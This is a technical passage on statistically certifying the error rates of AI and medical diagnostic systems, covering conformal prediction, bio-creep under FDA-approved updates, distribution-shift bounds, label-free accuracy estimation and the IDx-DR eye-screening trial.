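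The 90% is an average over calibration samples as well as over patients. The program's true success rate depends on which 99 cases are used to calibrate it. Across such sets, the rate varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and it is below 90% nearly half the time. A regulator approving one program wants a statement about that program, with a stated confidence, and Learn then Test provides one.

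For a yes-or-no question, a list with both answers always includes the correct answer but gives the doctor no information. Suppose 40% of patients get both answers and 60% get one. The overall guarantee allows 10% of lists to omit the correct answer, and all of those could be single-answer lists. The error rate among patients who get one answer could then be as high as 10/60, or 16.7%.

As the first section explained, no procedure, including these two, can give a useful guarantee for each individual without assumptions about the population. Suppose a type of patient occurs once in a million, and the system is always right about this type in one possible world and always wrong in another, otherwise identical world. A sample of 1,000 patients has a 99.9% chance of including nobody of this type, so the two worlds nearly always produce identical test results. In the second world, a valid 95%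 limit for this type must be 100% in at least 95% of samples. It must therefore also be 100% in at least 94.9% of samples from the first world, where the true error rate for this type is zero. A larger sample would help with this type, but there are always rarer ones. Assuming that similar patients have similar error rates gives tighter limits, but their validity depends on that assumption.

### Agreement with a larger model is a different claim

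A hospital without enough computer memory to run a large language model may want to run a compressed copy. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) describes a procedure that certifies how often the copy disagrees with the original and sends uncertain cases back to the original. The test covered eleven models and used 2,500 decisions about whether to accept or reject a finding extracted from a patient's record, half for calibration and half for testing. Compression cut the memory that one of the largest models needed from 146 to 43 gigabytes.

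With a target of 5%, the overall disagreement on test cases was at most 3.9% for every model at its chosen setting. But when a compressed copy of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, rejected a finding, the original disagreed 17.4% of the time. Rejections matter clinically because they remove a finding from view. Lazem and Teahan then set separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections. Three of the models could not be certified for rejections and had to send all of them to the original, two because they had too few rejections and one because it disagreed with its original too often.

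The study also shows how easily the same data can be used twice. In the main analysis of separate thresholds, Lazem and Teahan derived the candidate thresholds and the error limits from the same cases, so they describe the results as estimates rather than a formal certificate. In a stricter version that built the list of thresholds on separate cases, the most expensive model cost 48% as much as its original instead of 40%.

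Even the strict version certifies only agreement with the original. If the original is wrong on 10% of cases and the copy disagrees with it on 5%, the copy's error rate may be anywhere from 5% to 15%. On a different task, finding disease names in text, comparison with human labels confirmed that agreement and accuracy can diverge. The compressed model that disagreed too often to certify its rejections scored higher than its original on both datasets. OpenBioLLM-70B scored lower on one of them. A hospital that already has a certified error limit for the original can add the disagreement limit to it, but agreement with an untested model is not evidence that the copy is correct.

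### Testing each new version on the same cases

Labelled medical cases are expensive, so developers want to reuse their test cases when they update a system. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an experiment that retrained several kinds of algorithm over many rounds and tested every version on the same small dataset. The measured AUC rose substantially above the true one. This can happen even if developers never see the test cases, because they learn from the scores which changes suited those cases.

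How much the developer learns about the test sample depends on what the auditor reports. Suppose the auditor allows twenty attempts and says only "fail" until a version passes. Since every failure gives the developer the same message, the twenty versions are in effect a fixed list, and dividing δ by 20 is enough. If the auditor instead reports the number of errors on a 630-case test, there are 631 possible messages after the first attempt, and each could lead to a different second version. By the third attempt, the correction has to allow for almost 400,000 possible models.

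The reusable holdout, also called Thresholdout, limits the leak in another way. The developer submits a version to a program that holds the test data and compares the version's scores on the training and test data. If the two scores are close, the program reports the training score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the test score with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and the test data are used up after it has reported a set number of noisy test scores. In the experiment that the FDA describes, this method reduced the bias but made the reported scores less certain. It therefore suits a developer choosing among versions better than an auditor who needs a tight limit on the error rate, and a fresh sample is still safer for the final certificate.

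### A slow decline through approved updates

Regulators often accept a new version if it is worse than the old one by no more than a small margin, since proving exact equality is impossible. If each version is compared only with the one before it, the small losses can add up, even when every update is tested on a fresh sample. Drug researchers call this bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to a device. An update qualified if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than five percentage points below the previous version's and at least one of them had improved. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures swapping roles each time. If a device starts at 90% on both and every such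 update passes, both fall to 88.75% after two updates and 77.5% after twenty, even though each update satisfies the rule.

When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, sensitivity and specificity both ended well below where they started. Comparing every update with the original version prevents this decline, but lets a company discard later improvements. In a second simulation, where the proposed updates first improved performance and then alternately worsened and improved it, comparing with the original was the worst-performing policy.

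Feng and colleagues propose requiring each update to be acceptable when compared with every version approved so far. They also limit the total risk from repeated testing, so that the expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds is at most 0.2. A second policy restores some of that allowance when a new version proves better. Both policies controlled the decline, but in the second simulation, simply comparing each update with the latest version gave the best average performance, because the less demanding tests approved good updates sooner. These results assume that the population stays constant and that new, representative cases are available for every test.

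An absolute limit is a useful backstop. If every version must certify an error rate below 5%, updates cannot push a device's error rate far past 5% without a failed test, although the rate could still drift from 3% to nearly 5%.

### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree on future updates with the FDA when it first submits a device. The Congressional Research Service traces the legal authority for these plans to the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA issued its final guidance on 18 August 2025, replacing a December 2024 version (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer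 that departs from its authorised plan may be breaking the law.

In the examples summarised by *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a manufacturer could, without a new submission, retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms or extend a skin-lesion program to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. Adding a new kind of prediction, or offering the skin program directly to patients, would require a new submission. The plan must set acceptance criteria for each change and show that the rest of the device's performance does not get worse.

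In its December 2024 text, the FDA recommended comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which guards against bio-creep better than either comparison alone. It also asked manufacturers who reuse test data to explain how they would prevent developers from learning about the test set. If an update fails its test for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer should record the failure and not implement the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something outside the plan. A repeat is reasonable if, for example, a camera was broken, but an auditor should check how often tests are repeated.

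Bio-creep can also happen across products. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer gets clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Brown and Szewczyk explain that if the earlier device has been updated under a plan, the new device is compared with the version before those updates. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This slows any decline in performance, but the decline could still continue over a series of clearances.

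Approving a plan means approving a procedure for making new systems, and each system it produces still needs its own error limit. If a manufacturer tests ten updates at 95% confidence on separate samples, and all ten have true error rates just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Testing each update at 99.5% confidence keeps that chance below 5%. The guidance also allows updates that differ between hospitals. Each hospital then has a different f, and a test at one does not certify the system at another.

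### When an outside vendor changes the model

A hospital or bank may send its cases to a language model that another company runs, and that company may replace the model under the same name. Even if the hospital or bank leaves its own software unchanged, f has changed and the certificate no longer applies. A device manufacturer that relies on another company's model would also struggle to follow a change control plan, because it cannot carry out updates exactly as planned if the other company decides when they happen.

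The best protection is a contract that requires the vendor to keep a named version available and give notice before changing it. The buyer should also record which version produced each answer. If the vendor won't agree to such a contract, the buyer can detect many changes by periodically rerunning a saved set of cases and comparing the new answers with the old ones.

An auditor can also use such a set to extend a certificate to the new version without new labels. The old answers serve as an imperfect reference standard, so the new error rate is at most the old one plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose the old version's error rate has a certified limit of 6.3%. The auditor runs the new version on 3,000 randomly drawn cases for which the buyer saved the old answers, and 30 answers differ. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is 1.4%, so the new version's error rate is at most 7.7%. The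 confidence is now at least 90%, because either of the two 95% limits could be wrong. If a third of the answers had changed, the sum would be too high to be useful, and the buyer would need a new labelled sample.

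## What a bound is worth when the population changes

A certificate applies to the population that the test sample came from. After a population shift, the error rate may be higher, lower or the same, and the original test alone cannot show which. The auditor can still calculate a limit for the new population by assuming something about what changed, or by how much, but that limit is reliable only if the assumption is correct.

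### Three kinds of shift

Let P be the old population and Q the new one, both distributions over pairs of an input and a true answer.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same. An eye clinic near a retirement home sees older patients than a clinic elsewhere, but patients with identical photographs have the same chance of disease at both. A bank that advertises to students gets more applicants with short credit histories, but they default as often as similar applicants did before.

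*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines label shift as a change in the share of positives while positives and negatives each look the same as before. The eye program might move from a practice where 24% of patients have the disease to one where 5% do, with diseased eyes looking the same in both. A lender's default rate might rise from 5% to 20% while defaulters' files still resemble those of earlier defaulters.

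In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. When hospitals adopted new diagnosis codes during the coronavirus pandemic, the frequency of the codes and the relationships between them changed, and models trained on older records got worse, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*. In lending, the same application can carry a higher risk of default in a recession.

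Real changes often combine these shifts. When a disease is rarer it is often milder too, and the eye program missed more of the milder cases, so its sensitivity may fall along with the prevalence. A new camera changes the photographs but not the patients' eyes, and a dark patch that meant bleeding in the old photographs may be a shadow in the new ones. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* points out that the system can also cause a shift, because a new algorithm may change clinical practice and so the data it receives.

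### When the disease becomes rarer

Label shift is the easiest case to work out. If a share π of patients have the disease, s is the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

error rate = π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − c).

The table uses the eye trial's main results, rounded to a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. This specificity is corrected for enrichment, so the predictive values are slightly higher than those in the first section.

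| Per 10,000 patients | 24% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 2,088 | 435 |
| False alarms | 684 | 855 |
| Missed cases | 312 | 65 |
| Error rate | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 34% |

The error rate hardly changes, because it is an average of the miss rate (13%) and the false-alarm rate (9%), so it must lie between them. But the positive predictive value falls by more than half, as in the first section's example.

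The error rate changes more with the population when the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are further apart. The hypothetical lending model from the first section misses 40% of defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of good borrowers. If the default rate rises from 5% to 20%, the model's error rate rises from 11.5% to 16%, while its positive predictive value improves from 24% to 60%.

An auditor who has certified the two rates separately can therefore issue a limit for any prevalence. The eye trial's limits were 18.9% for misses and 13.5% for false alarms, each with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. At a prevalence of 5%, the error rate is then at most 13.8% and the positive predictive value at least 24%. If the prevalence is unknown, the error rate is still at most 18.9%. A single certificate for the overall error rate would not allow this calculation, which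 is another reason to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

Under label shift, the auditor can also estimate the new prevalence without any new diagnoses. If the program flags a share p of patients, then

π = (p − (1 − c))/(s + c − 1).

If the program flags 12.9% of a clinic's patients, the estimated prevalence there is (0.129 − 0.09)/0.78, or 5%. The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the false-alarm rate is really 10% rather than 9%, the same 12.9% implies a prevalence of 3.8%.

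Priye and colleagues tested this kind of correction on a system that routes users' requests and declines to answer when its confidence is low. The limit on errors among answered requests was 10%. When they raised the share of requests that fitted none of the system's categories to 30%, the old threshold gave an error rate of 24.7%. Reweighting the calibration data with the true new shares reduced the error rate to 6.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, it answered 68.7% and had an error rate of 13.3%. The correction therefore met the limit in this test when the true shares were known, but not when they were estimated, so a certificate that relies on it also depends on how accurate the estimates are.

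### Limits that assume the size of the shift

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know what kind of shift has happened but is willing to assume that it is small. One measure of size is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of cases. The cases on which the system is wrong are one such set, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + total variation distance.

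Suppose a system has a certified error rate of at most 5%, and 10% of its cases are now of a kind absent from the test. The other 90% are like the cases it was tested on. In the worst case, the system is wrong on every new case, and its error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. The distance between the two populations is at most 10 percentage points, so the general formula gives a bound of 5% + 10% = 15%.

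Another way to measure the shift is by how much more common any type of case has become. A type here means an input together with its true answer. If no type is more than Γ times as common as before, then the types that the system gets wrong are together at most Γ times as common, and

new error rate ≤ Γ × old error rate.

If no kind of case becomes more than twice as common in the new population (Γ = 2), a certified error rate of at most 5% becomes at most 10%. This formula suits accurate systems because the amount it adds for the change in population shrinks with the certified error rate. It gives no limit when the new population includes kinds of cases that were absent from the original one, because Γ is then infinite.

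A measure between these two is the variance V of the ratio of new to old frequency, taken over the old population. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

new error rate ≤ R + √(V R(1 − R)),

where R is the old error rate.

The table compares the formulas using the earlier system that was wrong on 3% of patients without cataracts and 23% of those with them. Cataract patients were 10% of the sample but are 30% of patients at a new clinic. The table treats the old error rates as exact.

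| What the auditor uses | Limit on the new error rate |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 20 points | 25% |
| Variance of the frequency ratio of 0.44 | 19.5% |
| No type more than 3 times as common | 15% |
| The new share of cataract patients and each group's error rate | 9% |

The first three limits are higher because they allow for any shift of that size, including one that falls entirely on cases the system gets wrong. The last limit assumes that the system does as well within each group as it did before. An auditor who knows which groups have grown should nearly always use that knowledge.

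These formulas involve no further sampling, so the auditor can substitute the upper confidence limit for the old error rate and keep the same confidence, but the first test must be stricter. A system needs 59 test cases without an error to certify 5% for the tested population, and 119 to certify 5% for every population in which no type of case is more than twice as common as in the tested one. If the auditor allows for a total variation distance of 10 points, no sample is large enough to certify 5%, because even a system that makes no errors on the tested population might be wrong on 10% of the new cases.

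The harder problem is justifying the assumed size. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) propose estimating it from the variation in the data already collected, a method they call heuristic. They also cite evidence that the error rates of published models rose by 50% to 100% when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image benchmarks by following the original instructions. A Γ of 1.5 would have been too small for many of those models, even though the researchers intended no change.

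For photographs, total variation can also be far too pessimistic. If a computer can always tell which of two cameras took a picture, the distance between the two sets of pictures is 100 points and the limit is useless, even if the system reads both equally well. The Wasserstein distance, roughly the average change needed to turn the old inputs into the new ones, suits this case better, and *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses it. Its method adds random noise to each input before the system answers. Two slightly different pictures then produce overlapping sets of noisy versions, so the system's average performance on them can't differ much. The method starts from an exact binomial limit on the original population and subtracts an allowance that grows with the distance. It can cover changes such as a modest shift in colour, but the certificate applies to the system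 with the noise included, which may be less accurate than the original.

### Reweighting the test cases

If the shift is a covariate shift, the auditor can estimate the new error rate by importance weighting. This is the method already used to correct an enriched sample, except that each input x gets its own weight, not just each kind of patient. The weight w(x) is the input's frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. The auditor counts each error as w(x) and each correct case as zero, then averages over all the cases. To estimate the weights, the auditor collects unlabelled inputs from the new population and trains a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. If there are equally many of each, the second model's odds of "new" estimate w(x).

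The estimate is right on average if the relation between input and answer is unchanged, every kind of input in the new population also occurs in the old one, and the weights are correct. Only the first condition cannot be checked without new labels, but the difficulty in practice is often getting the weights right, because frequencies are hard to estimate for inputs as complicated as photographs.

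Weighting also reduces the amount of information in the sample. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

In the cataract example, the 900 cases without cataracts each get a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, and the 100 with cataracts each get a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3. The 1,000 weighted cases are then worth about 692 unweighted cases. If half the new clinic's patients had cataracts, the 1,000 cases would be worth 360.

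The exact binomial limit doesn't apply to weighted cases, but the auditor can use it after randomly discarding some of them. The auditor keeps each case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. Here, that keeps every cataract patient and about 26% of the others, leaving about 333 cases that are a random sample from the new mix. With the expected 30 errors among them, the upper limit is about 12%. This is a valid certificate for the new clinic if the weights are right, and it requires no new diagnoses.

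### Prediction sets after a shift

Conformal prediction can use the same weights. With 99 calibration cases, the ordinary version sets the cut-off for a patient's list of diagnoses at the 90th smallest score. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration score its share of the total weight instead of an equal share, and assigns the new patient's share to a score of infinity. It sets the cut-off where the weight, added up from the smallest score, reaches 90%.

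A patient of a kind that was rare in the calibration sample has a large weight. If that weight is more than 10% of the total for the calibration cases and the patient combined, the cut-off is infinite and the list contains every diagnosis. With 99 calibration cases of weight 1, this happens to any patient whose weight is above 11. The list is then valid but useless, and the remedy is to collect more calibration cases of that kind.

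Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary prediction intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time when the population stayed the same and 82.2% of the time when the researchers shifted two of the inputs. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but the results varied more from split to split than they had without a shift, because weighting reduced the effective sample size. Since the researchers had created the shift, they could use the true weights, which a hospital would not know.

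Cauchois and colleagues doubt that regulators can often rely on such weights. They argue that a pure covariate shift is no more plausible than other shifts in typical practice, especially when something unrecorded affects the answer. Their robust version limits the size of the shift but assumes nothing about its kind. It calibrates the lists to a higher target so that the intended one still holds in the worst case. If the shift is measured by total variation, the guaranteed coverage is the calibration target minus the size of the shift, as *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes. To guarantee 90% after a shift of up to 5 points, the developer calibrates to 95%. This makes the lists longer, and a finite cut-off then requires at least 19 calibration cases instead of 9. To allow for 10 points, the developer would have to calibrate to 100%, so every list would contain every diagnosis.

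The guarantee fails if the shift is larger than the developer assumed. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) gives more useful predictions by treating covariate shift separately from changes in the relation between inputs and answers, instead of allowing for the worst combination of both. Someone still has to say how much that relation might have changed.

### Why new inputs are not enough

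Unlabelled data from a new population is usually easier to collect than labelled data, so it would be convenient to certify a system using unlabelled data alone. This is impossible without an assumption about how the new population differs from the old one.

1. The auditor knows everything about the old population, including its true answers, and has as many inputs from the new one as desired, but no answers to them.
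2. The system's new error rate depends on how often each answer goes with each input in the new population.
3. Two new populations can have exactly the same inputs and different answers.
4. By hypothesis, the auditor assumes nothing that would rule out either of them.

Suppose two towns send a bank identical sets of loan applications, but the main employer in the second town will close next year. The model's error rate is 5% in the first town and 40% in the second. Any procedure that uses only the applications and the old loans behaves the same way in both towns. As with the rare type of patient in the previous section, a procedure that is valid in the second town must therefore usually give a limit of at least 40% in the first as well. Since the answers could differ in any way, there is also a possible town where the model is always wrong, so the only valid limit is 100%. More applications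 don't help, because the argument holds for any number of them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. For an arbitrary classifier, the new accuracy can be worked out from this information only if the assumptions about the shift fully determine the new relation between input and answer. In that sense, estimating the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new population.

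Garg and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even without far-fetched towns, when the auditor knows that the shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift but not which. In a simplified version, the auditor sees only the flags at the clinic where the eye program flags 12.9% of patients.

| | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Patients with the disease | 5.0% | 13.5% |
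| Positive predictive value | 34% | 75% |
| Error rate | 9.2% | 6.9% |

Label shift assumes that the program's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, while covariate shift assumes that the probability that a flagged patient has the disease stays the same. Both are ordinary assumptions, and the flags are fully consistent with either. A few dozen confirmed diagnoses among flagged patients would probably show which one holds.

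*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which users will cancel. In one scenario users became less active, and in another a database fault wrongly recorded half of them as inactive. Recorded activity falls in both scenarios, but cancellations rise only in the first. Importance weighting was used to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the database was at fault. In the second case, assuming that nothing had changed was off by only 0.09, so weighting made the estimate worse.

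They propose recording how each input was produced, so that engineers can see which tables failed to update or join. The engineers can then reproduce the fault on old labelled cases and measure its effect. This works for faults that somebody thought to record. A bank or hospital should at least rule out a broken data feed before it reweights anything.

### Estimating the error rate without labels

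One reply to the impossibility argument is that real shifts are not chosen to defeat the system. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, observe that if the truth were ever the worst case, we would see systems with exactly 0% accuracy. A method that relies on some regularity in real shifts might therefore work well in practice, and researchers have tested several such methods.

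The simplest way to estimate the error rate on new cases uses the system's own confidence. If it attaches probabilities averaging 92% to its answers, the estimated error rate is 8%. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so this estimate is usually too low. Garg and colleagues proposed an alternative called average thresholded confidence. Suppose the system was wrong on 50 of 1,000 old cases, an error rate of 5%. The auditor finds the confidence score, say 0.62, that exactly 50 of those cases fall below. If 90 of 1,000 new cases fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 9%. In their experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But if the relation between inputs and correct answers changes while the inputs stay the same, the scores don't change and the estimate stays at 5%, whatever the true rate.

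Rosenfeld and Garg instead look for an upper limit on the new error rate. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the system on old cases and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If this training can't find a simple rule that fits the old cases and contradicts the system on the new ones, the system is probably still right. The method assumes that the system's error rate rises no more from old cases to new ones than its rate of disagreement with the critic, which the auditor can measure. Suppose the old error rate is 5%, and the critic disagrees with the system on 2% of old cases and 14% of new ones. The limit is then 5% + (14% − 2%) = 17%, plus an allowance for sampling error. At 95% confidence, the allowance is 8.7 percentage points with 1,000 cases from each population and 2.7 points with 10,000.

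The comparison of methods covers shifts from 11 image datasets. The table leaves out systems trained specifically to make old and new inputs look alike, and the assumption is less plausible for those systems.

| Method | How often the true error rate was no higher than the estimate | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 10.6 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30% | 6.7 points |
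| Critic, tighter version | 99% | 15.0 points |
| Critic, looser version | 100% | 28.1 points |

An unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time. The confidence methods gave estimates that were too low in 70% to 88% of cases, and the gap grew as the true error rate rose, so they were least reliable where a regulator would most need them. The critic's limits were nearly always valid but loose.

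The critic's record is impressive, but Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that their assumption is equivalent to their conclusion, apart from sampling error. A regulator who accepts the bound is trusting that the next shift will resemble those in the benchmarks. For the systems left out of the table, the tighter version of the bound held in only 75% of cases.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) later also found a flaw in how the critic is trained. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proves that with more than two possible answers, the training can miss the most damaging critic even with unlimited data, which makes the limit too low. Their corrected version found a stronger critic in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. But at high confidence levels, both versions failed more often than the stated rate. For yes-or-no systems, the two versions are the same.

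Recent estimates for medical images are more accurate on average. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the confidence scores separately for each class, such as each type of skin lesion, and averages several scores. On two sets of everyday images and one of skin lesions, its estimates of overall accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. But its estimates of sensitivity were off by 15.8 points, and those of positive predictive value by 24.1. Medical regulators care most about these two measures, and errors this large rule out using the method to certify them.

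Li and colleagues designed the method for changes in scanners and imaging procedures. They advise users to check that experts label cases the same way as before, that the patients are similar and, ideally, that the disease is about as common. They state that no guarantee is possible for arbitrary shifts and recommend a small labelled sample when the change is severe.

Choosing between systems is easier than certifying one. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at a different hospital without labels from that hospital. The rank correlation with their true performance was as high as 0.943, which for six models means that two adjacent models were swapped. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which model to test first, but the best of the six may still have an unacceptable error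 rate.

### What fresh labels cost

The exact binomial limit applies directly to a random labelled sample from the new population, so it requires no assumption about the shift. The test needs as many labelled cases as the original one. If the system also has a label-free estimate for each case, prediction-powered inference can combine these estimates with the sample, using the new labels to correct the estimates' bias.

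When a system outputs a list of possible diagnoses, certifying it for a new population requires labels for each diagnosis. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, consider a guarantee that the list contains the true diagnosis for at least 90% of the patients with each disease. They prove that if the population can change in any way, no method can provide this guarantee efficiently using only labels from the old population and inputs from the new one. At 95% confidence, their audit method needs at least 51 new confirmed cases of each disease to set finite cut-offs when there are five diseases, and 73 of each when there are fifty. Precise cut-offs require more cases. For a rare disease, finding 51 patients may cost far more than examining them.

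Recalibrating on new labels also can't fix a system that has become too inaccurate. When Priye and colleagues slightly changed the relation between requests and correct answers, recalibration brought the error rate among answered requests down to 8.7%, but the system answered only about half of all requests. When they doubled the severity of the change, no threshold passed the test, so the system had to decline every request.

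A hospital can usually get new labels within weeks by paying specialists to read more photographs. A bank has to wait for its borrowers to repay or default, and the population may have changed again by then.

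## How medical device regulators use error rates

Medical device regulators reduce the risk of population shift by authorising each device for a narrow use. The authorisation may specify the patients, the user and even the model of camera. Regulators then judge whether the error rate is acceptable within that use. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, the eye program from the earlier sections, in April 2018, three months after its maker applied. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

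### What the eye trial had to show

IDx enrolled 900 people at the ten practices between January and July 2017, and 892 of them completed every step. The main results cover 819 people. Abràmoff and colleagues had decided in advance that the trial would succeed only if the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals were above 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. This limited the chance of error to 2.5% for each test. Because the program had to pass both tests, neither needed a correction for multiple testing.

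| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value the confidence limit had to beat | 75% | 77.5% |
| Value assumed when planning the trial's size | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result of the main analysis | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The second row does not mean that the trial proved a sensitivity above 85%, because the interval extends down to 81.8%. A program with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would catch at least 173 of 198 patients in about one trial in five. The row is easy to misread because the paper's abstract calls values such as 85% "superiority endpoints" and prints ">85%" beside the sensitivity. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, calls them performance thresholds.

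The planned size of the trial confirms which values the limits had to beat. IDx planned for 149 patients with the disease. The sample-size formula used earlier, with 1.96 for a 2.5% chance of error and 1.036 for an 85% chance of passing, gives

n ≈ [(1.96√(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.036√(0.85 × 0.15))/(0.85 − 0.75)]² = 149.

The same calculation for specificity, with a 90% chance of passing, gives the 682 disease-free patients in the plan. So the planners assumed the program had a sensitivity of 85% and set out to exclude a value of 75%.

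Catching 161 of the 198 patients (81.3%) would have been enough to pass by the exact binomial method. The program would have had to catch 179, six more than it did, to get the confidence limit above 85%. If the true sensitivity is 87%, a trial with a good chance of showing that it exceeds 85% would need about 2,750 patients with the disease, or roughly 11,500 participants in all at the prevalence in this trial.

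According to the decision summary, the thresholds reflected expected enrolment as well as regulatory requirements. The number of patients a company can recruit limits any trial, but it is a poor reason to accept a particular miss rate.

The confidence limits support a stronger claim than the test required. With at least 95% confidence, the program both misses at most 18.2% of people with the disease and wrongly flags at most 11.7% of those without it. These limits are slightly lower than those in the first section because they come from the main analysis, which corrects specificity for enrichment.

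### What the authorisation covers

The authorisation covers screening for one disease, retinopathy, in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of it and are photographed with one camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA did not use existing data to extend the authorisation to children. The program flagged only 5 of the 11 people in the trial who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the label warns that it does not screen for glaucoma.

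The FDA weighed the remaining errors by their consequences. A missed case may delay treatment, but retinopathy progresses slowly, and the patient should be tested again later. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The argument about false alarms is convincing. The argument about missed cases depends on patients coming back, and Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. The miss rate matters much more for someone who takes one test and then stays away for five years.

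Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, and the trial didn't test any ophthalmologists against the program. The comparison favors the program but can't certify that it is better than an ophthalmologist.

A separate study tested whether the program gives consistent answers for the same person. Three operators using two cameras took ten sets of photographs of each of 24 people. The program rejected five of the 240 sets, and only one of its other 235 answers differed from the rest for the same person. Its output was therefore rarely erratic, but a program can also make the same mistake repeatedly, which this study would not detect.

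The published accounts differ on why 73 people are missing from the main results. Abràmoff and colleagues count 40 without a specialist grading and 33 with rejected photographs, while the decision summary gives 35 and 38 in some places. The worst-case analysis assumes that the specialists would have contradicted the program on every ungraded patient, according to the paper, or that every ungraded patient had the disease, according to the summary. Both report a sensitivity of 80.7% with a lower limit of 76.7%, still above the 75% goal.

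That analysis leaves out the patients whose photographs the program rejected. If the 10 of them who had the disease count as missed, the program caught 173 of 208, and the exact lower limit is about 77%, so the program still passes. The accounts differ only slightly, but the difference affects a number used to decide whether the device meets its goal, so a regulator should insist on a single reconciled count.

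### Comparison with a device already on sale

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the route to market affects what a manufacturer has to prove. The Congressional Research Service explains that devices in the highest class may need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer develops clinical evidence about the device itself. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. IDx-DR took this route, and its trial used absolute goals because there was no similar device to compare it with.

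The authorisation also created a new category, retinal diagnostic software, with conditions for every later product in it. Manufacturers must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, all with confidence intervals. They may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification, and they must measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera. These rules are statistically sound, but they set no minimum for any of the measures.

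Later products can use the 510(k) route, through which most authorised AI devices have reached the market. The benchmark can then be the performance of a device already on sale instead of an absolute goal. The eye program's maker, by then called Digital Diagnostics, used this route in 2022 for version 2.3, which had a new image-quality check. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reproduces the company's summary, which compares the two versions on 850 people from the original trial. The table adds head counts calculated from the percentages.

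| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who got an answer | 819 (96.35%) | 809 (95.18%) |
| Sensitivity | 87.37% | 87.69% |
| Specificity | 89.53% | 90.07% |
| People with the disease whom it flagged | 173 of 198 | 171 of 195 |

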